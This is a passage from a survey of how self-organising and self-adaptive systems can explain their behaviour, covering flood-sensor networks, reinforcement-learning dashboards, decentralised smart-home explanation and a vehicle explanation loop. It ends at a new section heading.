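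After a pilot interview with the director of the smart factory department, they held four interviews of about 45 minutes. They spoke to a process engineer who supervises production, a manager from another branch of the company, and two members of the data department. The interviewees described their own needs and those of colleagues in other roles:

- **Operators** want two or three sentences when they ask for them, perhaps with pictures of possible defects, but no graphs or formulas. An explanation should involve no more than about four rules.
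- **Team leaders** want more detail than operators, and can use graphs.
- **Production managers** care about overall performance and the causes of errors more than about single recommendations.
- **Process engineers** want to analyse the whole model, partly to improve the manufacturing process itself. For extrusion, it should have at most 15 to 20 rules.
- **Data scientists** want as much transparency as possible, including formulas, but would accept an opaque model that performed much better and passed rigorous statistical tests.

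Within each role, the need for explanations also depends on experience. Newer operators are grateful for them, while experienced staff find many recommendations obvious. But very experienced people may want more depth when the agent has found something they missed. Needs also differed between the two branches. In the branch where one person often runs several production lines, operators seemed to want explanations mainly when something went wrong.

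To meet these needs, one explanation that everyone can view in more or less detail would be better than a personal explanation for every user. The process engineer pointed out that when an operator can't solve a problem, a team leader or engineer comes to help, and helping is harder if each operator's screen explains the machine differently.

The study has the same weakness as the swarm survey, because the researchers interviewed no current operators. Two interviewees had started as operators, but both had since been promoted. Second-hand answers can be unreliable. In the pilot interview, the director expected that perhaps only data scientists would want to examine the whole model, but later interviews showed that process engineers wanted to as well. The agent didn't exist yet, so interviewees had to imagine using it. Since it would be one agent advising on machine settings, we can learn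 from the interviews how roles differ, but not about the problems of explaining a collective.

More recent studies also find that people need different levels of detail. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025) reports on emergency workers' views of information from robots, and suggests that senior responders may need it in more abstract form. The responders still relied mostly on talking to people at the site and looking for themselves. They would therefore want to check a drone fleet's explanation against these other sources.

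Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, interviewed eight practitioners who develop teams of language-model agents. The practitioners wanted summaries at different levels of detail at different moments. One, for example, sometimes needed an overview of all the agents' plans and sometimes the operations within a single plan. Another warned against examining one agent alone, because a later action by the team may make up for an earlier failure. An explanation that stopped at the first error could therefore blame an agent whose mistake made no difference. Sheng and colleagues focus on teams with a central coordinator. Finding the actions that belong together would be even harder in a self-organising system.

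None of these studies asked the people whom a decision affects, such as the hurricane survivors, so they don't show what those people would ask. Longo argues from the literature that when drones sort people by medical urgency, those people need access to information about the data and the system's performance, and that marginalised groups may need intermediaries to help them challenge the result. He recommends a brief reason for each role during a mission and a fuller account afterwards. He warns that an explanation can satisfy a formal requirement without enabling anyone to check or correct the decision.

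### Explaining an organisation that nobody designed

Yan and colleagues start from what there is to explain about a group of agents, rather than from what people ask. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiment. It describes four aspects of an organisation, illustrated here with a group of warehouse robots. Its *purpose* is what the agents work towards together, such as sending out every order by six o'clock. Its *structure* consists of roles and relationships, such as which robots pick goods and which carry them. Its *function* is how the work gets done, including how the robots divide up the aisles. Its *regulation* consists of norms and sanctions, such as a rule that loaded robots have right of way.

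For each aspect, people can ask what the requirements were, what the designers specified and what is true now. Suppose the specification assigns three robots to the loading dock but only one is there. Someone who asks why is comparing the specification with the current state, so the facility needs both to answer.

Who can give the explanation depends on how the organisation came about. If the designers wrote a specification that the robots can read, the designers, the robots and an outside observer can all give the explanation. If the designers built the roles into the robots' programs but gave the robots no description of them, the designers and an observer can still do so. If agents develop patterns of cooperation themselves, and each is aware of part of the pattern, they can explain what they know, but their accounts may conflict.

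In an emergent organisation, such as a swarm, the agents are unaware of the organisation and so cannot describe it. Yan and colleagues therefore conclude that only an external observer can explain it. Even the person who wrote the drones' rule has to watch the fleet to find out why it went east. The observer can be a software component of the explanation facility, separate from the agents, and it needs the individual messages as well as the overall pattern.

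An observer has to infer how the system is organised from its behaviour, and may infer too much. If several drones turn east shortly after drone 6, the observer might conclude that drone 6 is their leader, when its messages just happened to arrive early. People may accept this explanation too easily because they tend to look for an intention behind coordinated behaviour. Malle (2010), in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, describes an experiment in which participants gave beliefs and desires as reasons in 81 per cent of explanations for groups acting together, compared with 71 per cent for individuals. Malle suggests that people may see a group acting together as even more deliberate than a single person, though the experiment concerned human groups, not machines.

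A designer could avoid some of this guesswork by giving the agents explicit roles and goals. That would make the organisation easier to explain, but the agents would have to follow or maintain those roles, and the system might lose some of the flexibility that made self-organisation attractive.

### Capabilities these sources call for

Leue and colleagues derive nine general requirements for self-explaining systems from earlier literature. These include suitable content, presentation, timing and scope, as well as models of the system, its surroundings and the recipient. They apply to any such system, and the paper's running example is a smart coffee machine. For a self-organising system, the survey, the interviews and the account by Yan and colleagues suggest some more specific capabilities. An explanation facility should be able to:

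- count how many agents support each option, distinguish those with their own evidence from those that followed others, and show how the balance is changing
- answer "why not?" and "what if?" questions about routes and the allocation of tasks
- explain why the system failed to do something, by comparing what happened with what should have happened
- trace a result through several agents to a cause in their communication, hardware or design
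- start with a short answer and give more detail on request, using the same underlying account for everyone
- show how old and how complete its information is
- observe the collective from outside any single agent, and mark which parts of its account are inferences

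## Adaptive systems that explain themselves by their requirements

A system's requirements are statements of what it should do, which developers write before they build it. *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues, 2012) proposes that a self-adaptive system should keep a model of its requirements in memory while it runs, and use it to explain its behaviour. Bencomo and colleagues argue that goals and assumptions are closer to ordinary language than code is, so support staff may be able to answer a customer's question without asking a developer.

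### Goals, options and assumptions

Their first example is a goal model of an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. A *goal model* is a diagram that links what a system has to achieve to the ways it can achieve it. The robot's goal is to clean the flat, which it can do either at night or when the flat is empty. The model also contains *softgoals*, which are qualities that a system can achieve to varying degrees. The robot's softgoals are to keep energy costs low and to avoid tripping anyone up. Cleaning at night helps with energy costs but makes tripping more likely, while cleaning when the flat is empty has the opposite effects. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer either option.

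The developers break the tie by assuming that the robot won't be a tripping hazard at night, which removes the only objection to cleaning then. Bencomo and colleagues call this kind of assumption a *claim*. The developers can't verify the claim before the robot is in use, and no sensor measures tripping hazards, so they break the claim down until they reach statements that a sensor can check. There is no hazard if nobody is in the room and nobody has bumped into the robot. The software treats the room as empty while the light level stays constant, and rules out a bump while the motion sensor registers no shock.

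If someone turns on a light at night, the statement about the light level becomes false, which makes each claim above it false in turn, up to the top one. The software then re-evaluates the goal model, and the robot switches to cleaning when the flat is empty.

Suppose the owners later ask why the robot costs so much to run. The explanation is that it has to avoid tripping people up, and that it couldn't clean at night because the owners often got up and turned on the lights. In the example, the owners understand this but still don't want to pay, so the developers look through the robot's history and change its software to try again the following night before switching to daytime cleaning. Bencomo and colleagues acknowledge that the developers could have worked out the cause from ordinary logs, but it would have taken time.

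In *Run-Time Model Evaluation for Requirements Model-Driven Self-Adaptation*, Welsh and Bencomo originally proposed checking claims at runtime to spare developers from analysing every configuration a system might adopt and when it should adopt it. If developers record what they are unsure about and the system checks it later, the system can cope with some conditions that nobody fully foresaw. The explanation facility uses the same mechanism.

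### One adaptation in a flood-prediction network

The main example in the 2012 paper is GridStix, a wireless sensor network that predicts floods. Researchers installed versions of it on the River Ribble in north-west England and the River Dee in North Wales. The Ribble version had 14 nodes, which ran on batteries and solar panels and measured the depth and flow of the water. The nodes calculated the prediction together, passing partial results down the river to a gateway node, which sent the outcome to Lancaster University over the mobile phone network.

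The nodes could communicate by WiFi or Bluetooth. In laboratory tests, WiFi's longer range gave the data more routes to the gateway, so the network was less likely to break up if a node failed. But WiFi used more power. The developers therefore specified settings that prioritised saving energy when the river was quiet. When it was high or in flood, the priority was to keep the network together, because the prediction becomes less accurate as nodes drop out.

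The choice of WiFi during a flood depended on the claim that Bluetooth was too risky. The developers had reason to doubt this claim, because river banks, rain and trees absorb radio signals, and the laboratory had none of these. They broke the claim down into two conditions, both of which must hold:

- The river is above its safe depth, or soon will be.
- Bluetooth breaks up the network more than WiFi does, or there is too little data to tell.

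The second condition keeps the original assumption in force until there is enough evidence against it. The adaptation then happens in five steps:

1. The river is in flood and the nodes are using WiFi, as specified. The monitoring software has by now collected data for the required minimum period, and the data show that Bluetooth breaks up the network no more than WiFi does. (The paper has "no less" at this point, but its formula and the outcome require "no more".)
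2. The second condition becomes false.
3. The claim that Bluetooth is too risky therefore becomes false as well.
4. The software evaluates the goal model again. Bluetooth now has a better overall effect on power use and resilience than WiFi.
5. The software replaces the WiFi component with the Bluetooth component.

Bencomo and colleagues summarise an explanation as why = {what, how, history}. The "what" is that the network kept working longer, the "how" is that it used Bluetooth instead of WiFi, and the "history" is the monitoring data and the events that followed from it. By 2014 the same researchers had designed a small formal language for such explanations. Each entry records the softgoal that the change serves, the change itself, the claim that proved false, and the cause. In plain English, the entries for this adaptation would read roughly: "GridStix changed from WiFi to Bluetooth to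 save energy, because the claim that Bluetooth is too risky proved false. It proved false because there was enough data to show that Bluetooth broke up the network no more than WiFi did."

Bencomo and colleagues tested this adaptation only in a simulator, because the network on the Ribble was no longer operating. They built the simulator from several months of data from the river and added random node failures. They compared GridStix with and without claim checking, varying only the cloud cover, which limits solar power. Claim checking did not help above about 40 per cent cloud. At 30 per cent, the network produced useful predictions for about 250 hours with claim checking and 180 hours without it. These figures are averages of three runs. They support claim checking as a way to adapt, but the researchers did not test the explanations on anyone.

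### What these explanations leave out

The approach uses the same model to make a change and to explain it, so the stated reason is the reason the software used. This advantage is hard to get in other ways. A facility with a separate explanation model, such as the MAB-EX loop described in a later section, has to keep that model consistent with the system.

An explanation can describe a decision accurately and still rest on a false assumption about the river. GridStix gave priority to saving energy when the river was quiet, so much of its data on Bluetooth may have come from quiet periods. Good performance in those periods would not prove that Bluetooth copes with a flood. The developers can also make mistakes in the model. For example, according to the paper's text, any one false statement at the lowest level overturns the claim about Bluetooth, but the formula joins some of these statements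 with "or", so two of them would have to be false. If a mistake like this got into the software, the network would adapt wrongly and still give a clear explanation.

The explanations also depend on what the developers wrote down in advance, so they cannot include a goal the developers left out. Bencomo and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits systems with a limited number of predefined options, and that options that emerge while the system runs need further research.

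This is a serious limitation when the cause lies in interactions between components. GridStix has many nodes, but its goal model describes the network as a whole. Suppose several nodes send their data through the same neighbour and its battery runs down, cutting off every node behind it. The monitoring software would detect that the network had broken up but couldn't explain why, because the model doesn't describe how the load on one node depends on the routes of the others. The developers could add a claim about this only if they had anticipated the problem.

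The ten drones from the first section are an even harder case. A goal model of the fleet would have finding the hiker as the goal, and searching north and searching east as the options. "The fleet went east to find the hiker" would be true, but the same reason would have applied to going north, so it doesn't answer the family's question. The developers might have recorded the claim that the area most drones favour is the better one. That claim was false that afternoon, but no drone had the information to check it. Requirements show what a choice was for, but they explain why the system chose one option over another only if the options serve the goals differently, or if the system has observed something that favours one of them.

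These explanations also don't suit every recipient. The GridStix explanations were meant for support staff, who must know the goal model to understand them fully. A resident who asks why no flood warning came would instead need to know whether the change to Bluetooth had made the prediction less accurate.

### When the system learns how to adapt

A goal model requires developers to estimate how each option affects each goal, which they often can't do before the system is running. They may know that an extra feature will slow down a website, for example, but not by how much. Some systems therefore use *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and learns from a numerical score called the reward. The software learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. In *deep* reinforcement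 learning, a neural network produces these estimates, and nobody can find the reasons for a decision by inspecting the network.

Developers still have to write the reward formula, and they can get it wrong. To help them find such mistakes, Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, used an existing technique called *reward decomposition*. It divides the reward into parts, one for each goal, and trains a separate sub-learner on each part. The system adds up the sub-learners' estimates for each possible action and chooses the action with the highest total. Developers can then see how much each goal contributed to the choice.

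They tried this on SWIM, a simulator of a web application that other researchers use as a standard test case. The application can add or remove servers. It can also change how many of its pages include optional content, such as recommendations, which brings in revenue but takes more computation. The reward was:

total reward = 4 × user satisfaction + 2 × revenue + 1 × running costs

User satisfaction depends on how quickly pages load. The figure for running costs is negative and falls further with every server in use.

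When requests rose in one scenario, the learner cut the servers from ten to eight and switched off the optional content, giving up revenue for satisfaction and lower costs. The revenue sub-learner favoured adding a server throughout, but the system did not add one until after the thirteenth step. The table below uses invented numbers to show the pattern that Feit and colleagues found at that step, and leaves out the actions that change the optional content. The worst action for each goal is set to zero, so the table shows only the differences between actions.

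| Goal | Add a server | Change nothing | Remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Revenue | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Running costs | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The system changes nothing, because that option has the highest total, 2.6. User satisfaction contributes most to that total, but its contribution would be almost the same if the system added a server. Without running costs, adding a server would score higher, by 2.4 to 2.2. Feit and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their real figures, where running costs decided the outcome despite their relatively small influence.

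The technique can also produce a sentence for each decision, naming the action that one goal alone would have favoured and then the goal that dominated the actual decision. At the thirteenth step, the sentence would presumably say that revenue favoured adding a server but that user satisfaction mattered more. This would mislead someone who asks why the system did nothing rather than add a server, because user satisfaction was the largest contribution but running costs were the decisive one. A developer can work that out from a chart of the contributions, but not from the sentence.

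To avoid overwhelming developers, the dashboard highlights only some decisions, such as those where a sub-learner strongly favoured a different action. Developers set the threshold. Over 62,000 time steps, the dashboard highlighted anything from almost none of the decisions to all of them, depending on the threshold.

Reward decomposition explains less than the goal models did. GridStix could explain why it expected Bluetooth to serve its goals, because the claim and the data were readable. Reward decomposition shows that a sub-learner predicts an action will serve a goal, but the reasons for that prediction are hidden in a neural network. The contributions are also harder to interpret when effects take time. For example, a new server needs time to start up, whereas switching off optional content helps at once.

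The technique also explains only one learner at a time and ignores what other learners decide. Suppose two web applications, each with its own learner, share a pool of servers. If one takes the last free server, the other may cut its optional content, and the explanation for the cut would mention satisfaction, revenue and costs but not the first application. Feit and colleagues acknowledge that collaborating systems would need an extended version. Robot teams with learned behaviour, covered in a later section, always have this problem.

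### Could engineers use the explanations?

Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches to self-explanation are still conceptual. Reward decomposition is further along, because software engineers have tried it out. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) gave them the dashboard for SWIM in an online questionnaire, reported in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*. They analysed the 54 completed questionnaires and excluded 23 unfinished ones. Of the 54 participants, 82 per cent were students or researchers and 11 per cent worked in industry.

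The participants answered eight single-choice questions covering 21 time steps. They didn't see the formula for the reward, so they had to infer the system's priorities from the dashboard. On average they got 76 per cent of the answers right, compared with 21 per cent for random guessing. A third of the participants answered all eight correctly.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on why the system was in a certain state | 80% |
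| Correct answers on which goals the system was pursuing | 77% |
| Correct answers on why it chose one action and not another, and how certain it was | 72% |
| Positive and negative ratings of usefulness | 64% and 15% |
| Positive and negative ratings of ease of use | 53% and 28% |

Participants did worst on the contrastive questions, two of which took them especially long. Overall, they gave 0.67 correct answers per minute, or one every minute and a half, which is fast enough for debugging but too slow for an operator with only half a minute to spare. Only 22 of the 54 participants correctly answered all the control questions, which tested whether they had understood the introduction. Those 22 did somewhat better than the whole group on the main questions, answering 82 per cent correctly.

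The study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues thought it would be unfair to compare the participants with people who had no dashboard, since those people could only guess, but a study could have tested that assumption. The dashboard also displays ordinary information, such as the number of servers and the actions taken, and participants may have answered some questions from that alone. Comparing them with people who used the same dashboard without the explanations would show how much the explanations add.

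The journal version of the study has a stronger design. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) split 73 software engineers into groups with and without the dashboard, and also asked them how confident they were in their answers. Measuring confidence is useful because an explanation can make people more certain without making them more accurate.

### Querying the system's history

Feit and colleagues, in their survey of related work, describe how Parra-Ullauri and colleagues explain adaptive systems, including some that learn, by recording what happened. The system maintains a *temporal graph*, a network of linked records that also stores how the records and links change over time. People can query this history after an event, or query the running system and see the results live.

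If GridStix had such a history, an engineer could look up every time the network changed to Bluetooth and then lost a node within an hour, even if no goal or claim mentioned lost nodes. If the history included the messages between nodes, she could also look for the overloaded neighbour that the goal model leaves out. With the ten drones, a query for every change of opinion in the first minutes could reveal the two early switches that tipped the fleet towards east.

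However, the engineer has to know what to look for and write the query in a special language. The result shows only the order of events, so she still has to judge which of them caused the others. The history also grows quickly. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues later kept the stored history to a manageable size with software that selects interesting moments by detecting patterns of events. But this software may discard a message that mattered, since two ordinary messages among hundreds don't look interesting when they arrive.

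### Putting explanations into words

Metzger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models could turn their dashboard into a conversation, which is how people usually explain things to each other. *TalkToAgent* (2025) does something similar for reinforcement learning systems that control industrial processes. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and the software runs a suitable explanation tool. A language model then writes the answer using the question, the tool's results, a description of the system and instructions for reading any charts. Users can adjust the answer's maximum length.

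With this arrangement, the user doesn't need to learn a query language or a complicated dashboard, and an engineer can check the answer against the tool's results. The answer is reliable only if the tool is right and the language model reports its results accurately. The length setting helps give operators short answers and engineers long ones, but the language model still determines what to omit. If limited to one sentence on why the web application added no server, it might mention user satisfaction, the largest contribution, and leave out the running costs that determined the decision.

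## A smart home explained by its own devices

GridStix could explain its change of radio because its developers had written down its goals and assumptions beforehand. Nobody can do this for a whole smart home, because no developer sees the full combination of devices. The owner buys a heater from one company and blinds from another, then adds a television a year later and moves a lamp. The devices still affect each other because they share the same rooms, air and light.

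Researchers at the engineering school Télécom Paris and the French electricity company EDF have worked on this problem for several years. In *A Decentralized Approach to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence for Autonomic Systems*, Houzé, Diaconescu and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation facility that queries the devices one after another instead of consulting a model of the home. They designed it for when the home fails to solve a problem, or solves it in a way that surprises the occupant. In an article for *Bulletin No 116* (2022) of AfIA, the French association for AI, three of them object that the MAB-EX loop, which the next section describes, treats the control system as a single block, while control in a smart home is often spread over many devices.

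### One component per device

Each device gets a *local explanatory component*, a small program that can read the device's measurements and contains knowledge about its behaviour. A central program, called the *Spotlight* or coordinator, receives the occupant's question and passes it to the relevant component. The Spotlight needs no knowledge of heating or lighting, only a way to find the right component.

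Components for different makes of device need a common language. In *A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes* (Houzé, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2022), each component translates its device's variables into shared events and *predicates*, which are statements that can be true or false. A reading of 16 °C might become "the living room is cold". The translation has to be adjustable while the home is running, because "cold" can mean a different temperature in January than in July.

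### Conflict, abduction and negation

The Spotlight and the components work through a question using an algorithm called D-CAN, short for Decentralised Conflict-Abduction-Negation. It comes from a model of how people argue. Houzé, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2021), in *Using Decentralized Conflict-Abduction-Negation in Policy-Making*, set out its three operations:

- A *conflict* is a mismatch between what is true and what someone wants or expects. Each predicate can have a number, its *necessity*, which is positive if someone wants or expects the predicate to be true and negative if they want or expect it to be false. If the living room is cold and the occupant's necessity for "the living room is cold" is −50, there is a conflict with an intensity of 50.
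- *Abduction* means inferring a likely cause from an effect. A component looks for something that could have made the predicate true and transfers the conflict to that cause. The intensity falls slightly, because the guess may be wrong.
- *Negation* means considering the opposite of the conflict, such as an action that would remove it, and working out what would follow. For smart homes, the researchers replaced negation with a simulation and called the result D-CAS, because a physical system can't simply deny what its sensors have measured.

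The Spotlight finds the component responsible for a predicate, sends it the conflict and waits for one of three replies. If the component replies with a cause, the Spotlight repeats the process with the component responsible for that cause. If the component replies with an action, the Spotlight treats the action as done and looks for new conflicts among its consequences. If the component gives up, or no component is responsible, the Spotlight returns to an earlier conflict and tries another cause. The search ends when no conflicts are left. The occupant then receives the record of the search as the explanation.

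### Why is the living room cold?

The paper's household example starts with a question about a low temperature. The Spotlight sends the question to the temperature controller's component, which checks its measurements and looks for a possible cause. The Spotlight then passes this cause to the next component. The example ends there without naming the cause, so the table below continues it with an invented one. The intensity falls by 5 with each guess, as it mostly does in the paper's longer car crash example.

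| Step | Component | Conflict it receives | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature controller | Living room cold, −50 | The reading is 16 °C. The heater may be off. |
| 2 | Heater | Heater off, −45 | The heater is on at full power. |
| 3 | Temperature controller | Living room cold, −50 | A window may be open. |
| 4 | Window opener | Window open, −45 | The window is open. Consider closing it. |
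| 5 | Air sensor | Air stuffy if the window closes, −30 | No other remedy known. |

The search stops after step 5 because there are no components left to query. The occupant could then read an explanation that combines information no single component had: "The living room is cold because the window is open. The heater is on at full power. Closing the window would warm the room but make the air stuffy."

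The search can also stop earlier if its intensity falls too low. If components ignore any conflict with an intensity below 30, a question that starts at 50 can reach causes four steps back, and one that starts at 80 can reach ten. A component can also refuse to do disruptive work for a low-intensity question. For example, the heater might not run a self-test that would interrupt the heating unless the occupant asks again with a higher intensity.

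Because the intensity represents both how much the occupant cares and how uncertain the guesses are, a long chain of well-established causes can end too soon. Manufacturers would also have to agree on a scale, or guesses from a component that deducts little would be passed further than guesses from one that deducts more.

### Causes that no component knows

A component can suggest a cause only if it has some way to identify it as a candidate. *What Should I Notice?* (Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who switches on a new television for the first time, and the lights dim and the blinds go down. She suspects the television even if she doesn't know the home's rules and has never seen this happen before, because the first use of a new television is a memorable recent event.

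The researchers wrote a program that imitates this reasoning. They assume that memorable events usually take few words to single out. "The hottest day ever recorded" is a shorter description than "the 182nd day of seven years ago", for example. The program measures the length of a description in bits. In one of their set-ups, it needs about 3 bits to specify yesterday and 18 to specify the day 300 days ago. An event's memorability is then

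M(e) = |K_exp(e) − K_d(e)|

where K_d(e) is the length of the shortest description the program finds for the event e, and K_exp(e) is the average length for similar events. When the program looks for a cause, anything already known from the effect is free. If the lights dimmed in the living room, a description of another event there doesn't have to spend bits on the location.

To test this, the researchers generated about 2,500 television and light events covering 100 days, ending with the first use of a new television and a dimming of the light. The program correctly identified the new television as the cause. But this is one success on artificial data, and an event can be memorable without being able to cause the effect. If the woman had also plugged in a new toaster that evening, the program might have identified the toaster as the cause.

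In a second test, the researchers simulated a four-room house over 420 days and added about 20 disturbances, such as heater failures and unusual weather. They used memorability to detect the disturbances, and some errors came from flagging ordinary events that were merely recent. In their article for AfIA, the researchers argue that a system for handling unusual situations must be allowed some mistakes, because they leave little data to learn from. That seems reasonable as long as the occupant can see which parts of an explanation are guesses.

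### When every device works correctly

In the table, the heater and the window opener both worked correctly, but their combined actions left the room cold. The search could find this explanation because the temperature controller's component included the fact that open windows cool rooms.

*To do or not to do* (Fadiga, Houzé and colleagues, 2021) gives a harder example. An occupant finds her home unexpectedly cold, although no component reports a fault. She recently moved a lamp closer to the thermometer, and the lamp is on for longer because the winter days are short. Its heat raises the thermometer's reading.

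D-CAN would probably fail here. Suppose the thermometer reads 20 °C while the rest of the room is at 17 °C. The controller's component checks the reading, finds no sign of cold and may stop there. If it accepts the occupant's report of cold instead, it can suggest that the heater is off. The heater's component can then reply that the controller switched the heater off because the reading had reached 20 °C. This leads back to the thermometer, which is correctly measuring the warm air around it. No component contains a link between the lamp and the thermometer. Memorability might not help either, because an ordinary smart lamp doesn't detect that someone has moved it, so the home has no record of the move.

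Fadiga and colleagues propose that the home find such links by experiment. It would switch the lamp on and off and use a statistical test to check whether the thermometer's readings differ. Experiments can also separate direct from indirect effects. Suppose a person's presence switches on the heater, which warms the room. Presence would be correlated with warmth, but the correlation would disappear when the home kept the heater off, which means the effect is indirect. Some experiments are impossible, because the home can't set a room's temperature without using the heater or some other device. For such variables it relies on correlations, so the links it finds may not be causal.

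In a simulated home, this method produced a network of causes close to the true one. A real home would be harder. Thirty devices have 870 possible one-way links, although Fadiga and colleagues point out that many devices affect only their surroundings, so fewer links are worth testing. Occupants may dislike lamps that switch themselves on and off, and the home would have to repeat the experiments whenever someone moved the furniture. The method also produces a single causal model of the home, which D-CAN was supposed to make unnecessary. A compromise would be to give each component only the links that concern its own device.

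D-CAN could not explain some collective decisions even if every component had a record of all its links. If each of the ten drones in the first section had a component, that component could identify the message that made its drone switch to east. But D-CAN's search follows one cause at a time, and the fleet chose east because of the balance of all the messages, which no component would have measured.

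### What the design gains and what stays central

The main advantage is that the owner can add a device without anyone rebuilding a model of the home. The device comes with its own component, the Spotlight registers which predicates that component handles, and the other components don't change. Manufacturers may also want to keep some of a device's measurements or workings secret, and a local component could answer questions without revealing them all.

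But because the other components stay unchanged, they have no information about the new device. If a new tumble dryer overheats the utility room, the dryer's component can report that the dryer gives off heat, but the search reaches that component only if another one suggests a heat source as the cause.

The Spotlight remains central. It keeps the register of components, directs the search and is the occupant's only point of contact, so if it fails, the home can keep running but can't explain itself. Its central role is partly deliberate. *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues, 2022) argues that users expect one coherent explanation, as if a single agent had made all the decisions. The shared predicates also centralise control, since every manufacturer has to adopt them.

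*Ambient Reflection* (Burmeister, Altakrouri and Schrader, 2015) also relies on devices that describe themselves, but its purpose is to explain how to use devices without visible controls, such as those that respond to gestures. Its framework merges the descriptions of connected devices into instructions for the whole group. An occupant could learn from these which gesture dims the lamp, but not why the lamp dimmed last night, because the descriptions only cover what devices can do. A Spotlight could still use them as a list of what each device is able to affect.

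### Tests and newer systems

The researchers built a proof of concept for a smart home and evaluated it qualitatively. They later built a physical model house with sensors and ran several realistic scenarios on it. Neither test appears to have involved occupants. The prototypes show that the components and the Spotlight can work together, but not how often the explanations are right or whether people understand them. *SmartEx* (2024), which presents a competing system, criticises the architecture for handling only simple rules about single devices, not rules about groups of devices.

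Explanations can be tested in people's homes. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) reports how 18 people in 10 British households used a smart heating application with radiator valves, built for the study, over seven weeks. A similar study of D-CAN would need homes with several kinds of device, because a heating system alone would give the Spotlight little to coordinate.

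Newer systems mostly explain the rules that control a home. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) covers homes in which the highest-priority rule overrides the others when rules conflict. It uses counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for another outcome, such as "the blinds would have stayed up if the television had been off". ExplainTAP, a tool by Gallo, Maenza and colleagues, detects when one rule indirectly triggers another, such as when a rule that airs the house cools it enough to start the heating. *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems*, by Peña-Cáceres, Mestre and colleagues, uses a language model to explain a home's adaptations as they happen, in words suited to each user.

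*SHACR* (2026) also helps to fix the problem. A language model queries a graph of the home, finds rules that give contradictory commands to the same device, explains the contradiction and suggests a repair. If the user approves, the system makes the change and checks whether the contradiction has gone. This check is an advantage over D-CAN, which can only simulate a remedy. But SHACR would not reveal the problem with the lamp and the thermometer, where no two rules contradict each other. The language model might guess the cause if the graph showed the lamp next to the thermometer, but someone would have had to update the graph when the lamp moved. Houzé and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of complete model because homes change too often.

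## Cars and ferries with an explanation loop

A written model suits road traffic better than a smart home. The vehicles at a junction keep changing, but the right-of-way rules stay the same, and engineers specify them before anyone drives. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a loop that uses a written model to explain a system's behaviour at runtime. The loop is called MAB-EX, after its four steps: monitor, analyse, build and explain. It adapts the monitor, analyse, plan and execute loop that many self-adaptive systems use, but developers can add MAB-EX to other systems too.

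### One stopped car, four steps

In their example, roadworks have narrowed a road. Cars that approach the narrow section register by radio with an obstacle controller, which tells each driver to pass or to stop. One driver has to stop although the roadworks are in the opposite lane and the road ahead of her looks free. She has to stop because a car is already coming through from the other side and an emergency vehicle further back has registered for priority, but she may not be able to see either of them.

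The monitoring step collects the data that an explanation might need. Here it collects only the car's lane and the controller's reply, but a larger system could also record speeds, earlier explanations and the driver's facial expressions.

The analysis step determines whether anything needs explaining. Someone may have asked a question, or the software may have detected something unusual, such as irregular sensor readings or a series of contradictory commands. In the example, the developers have specified that an explanation is needed only when a car approaches in this lane and the controller refuses it entry, so the driver doesn't have to ask for one.

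Developers could hardly list every such situation for a whole city. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to decide when to explain. At each step, the model receives the passenger's latest request, the taxi's current manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings, and outputs a tag for either explaining or staying silent. Its instructions are to stay silent about ordinary driving. The summary omits objects more than 50 metres away, so it would not include a distant emergency vehicle, though the model might still flag the unexpected stop for explanation.

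The build step finds the reasons in the explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions. Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two kinds of model. One is a tree with "vehicle stops" at the top and possible reasons below it, in increasing detail. Each reason has a condition that the software can check and a sentence in plain language. Engineers can add a tree to an existing system with little or no change to that system. But the tree only shows which conditions were true when the car stopped, not which ones the controller acted on. If a fault stopped the car while an emergency vehicle was also registered, the tree would wrongly give the emergency vehicle as the reason.

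The other kind of model consists of short rules that a computer can run, each annotated with a reason. One rule refuses entry while cars are passing in the opposite direction, and another refuses it while a priority vehicle is registered. The same rules can also run the obstacle controller, in which case the explanation comes from the rules that made the decision, as in GridStix. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the software searches past states for the event that put the vehicle on the list, and finds that an emergency vehicle registered. The software could also run the rules forward to estimate when she can pass, but the paper only suggests this.

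In the last step, the facility uses a *recipient model* to turn the result into an explanation for a particular recipient. The model describes the format, level of detail and topics that suit a person or group. The recipient can also be another machine, which would need data instead of a sentence. The driver in the example reads that entry is disallowed because other cars are passing in the opposite direction and a priority vehicle is registered. This is correct, but it leaves out that either reason alone would have stopped her. To find out whether she would have got through without the emergency vehicle, the software would have to run the rules again without it.

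More detailed explanations don't always reassure people more. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) played spoken explanations to 39 people in a driving simulator. Vague and specific explanations had similar positive effects on passengers' feelings of safety and anxiety, but only the specific ones affected their desire to take over the driving. A recipient model for passengers should therefore include whether they can take over. An explanation also doesn't have to be a sentence. Leue and colleagues describe a passenger whose usual route has become slower than another because of construction works. The traffic management system shows her the faster route on her car's navigation display before she notices the problem.

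### When the model has no answer

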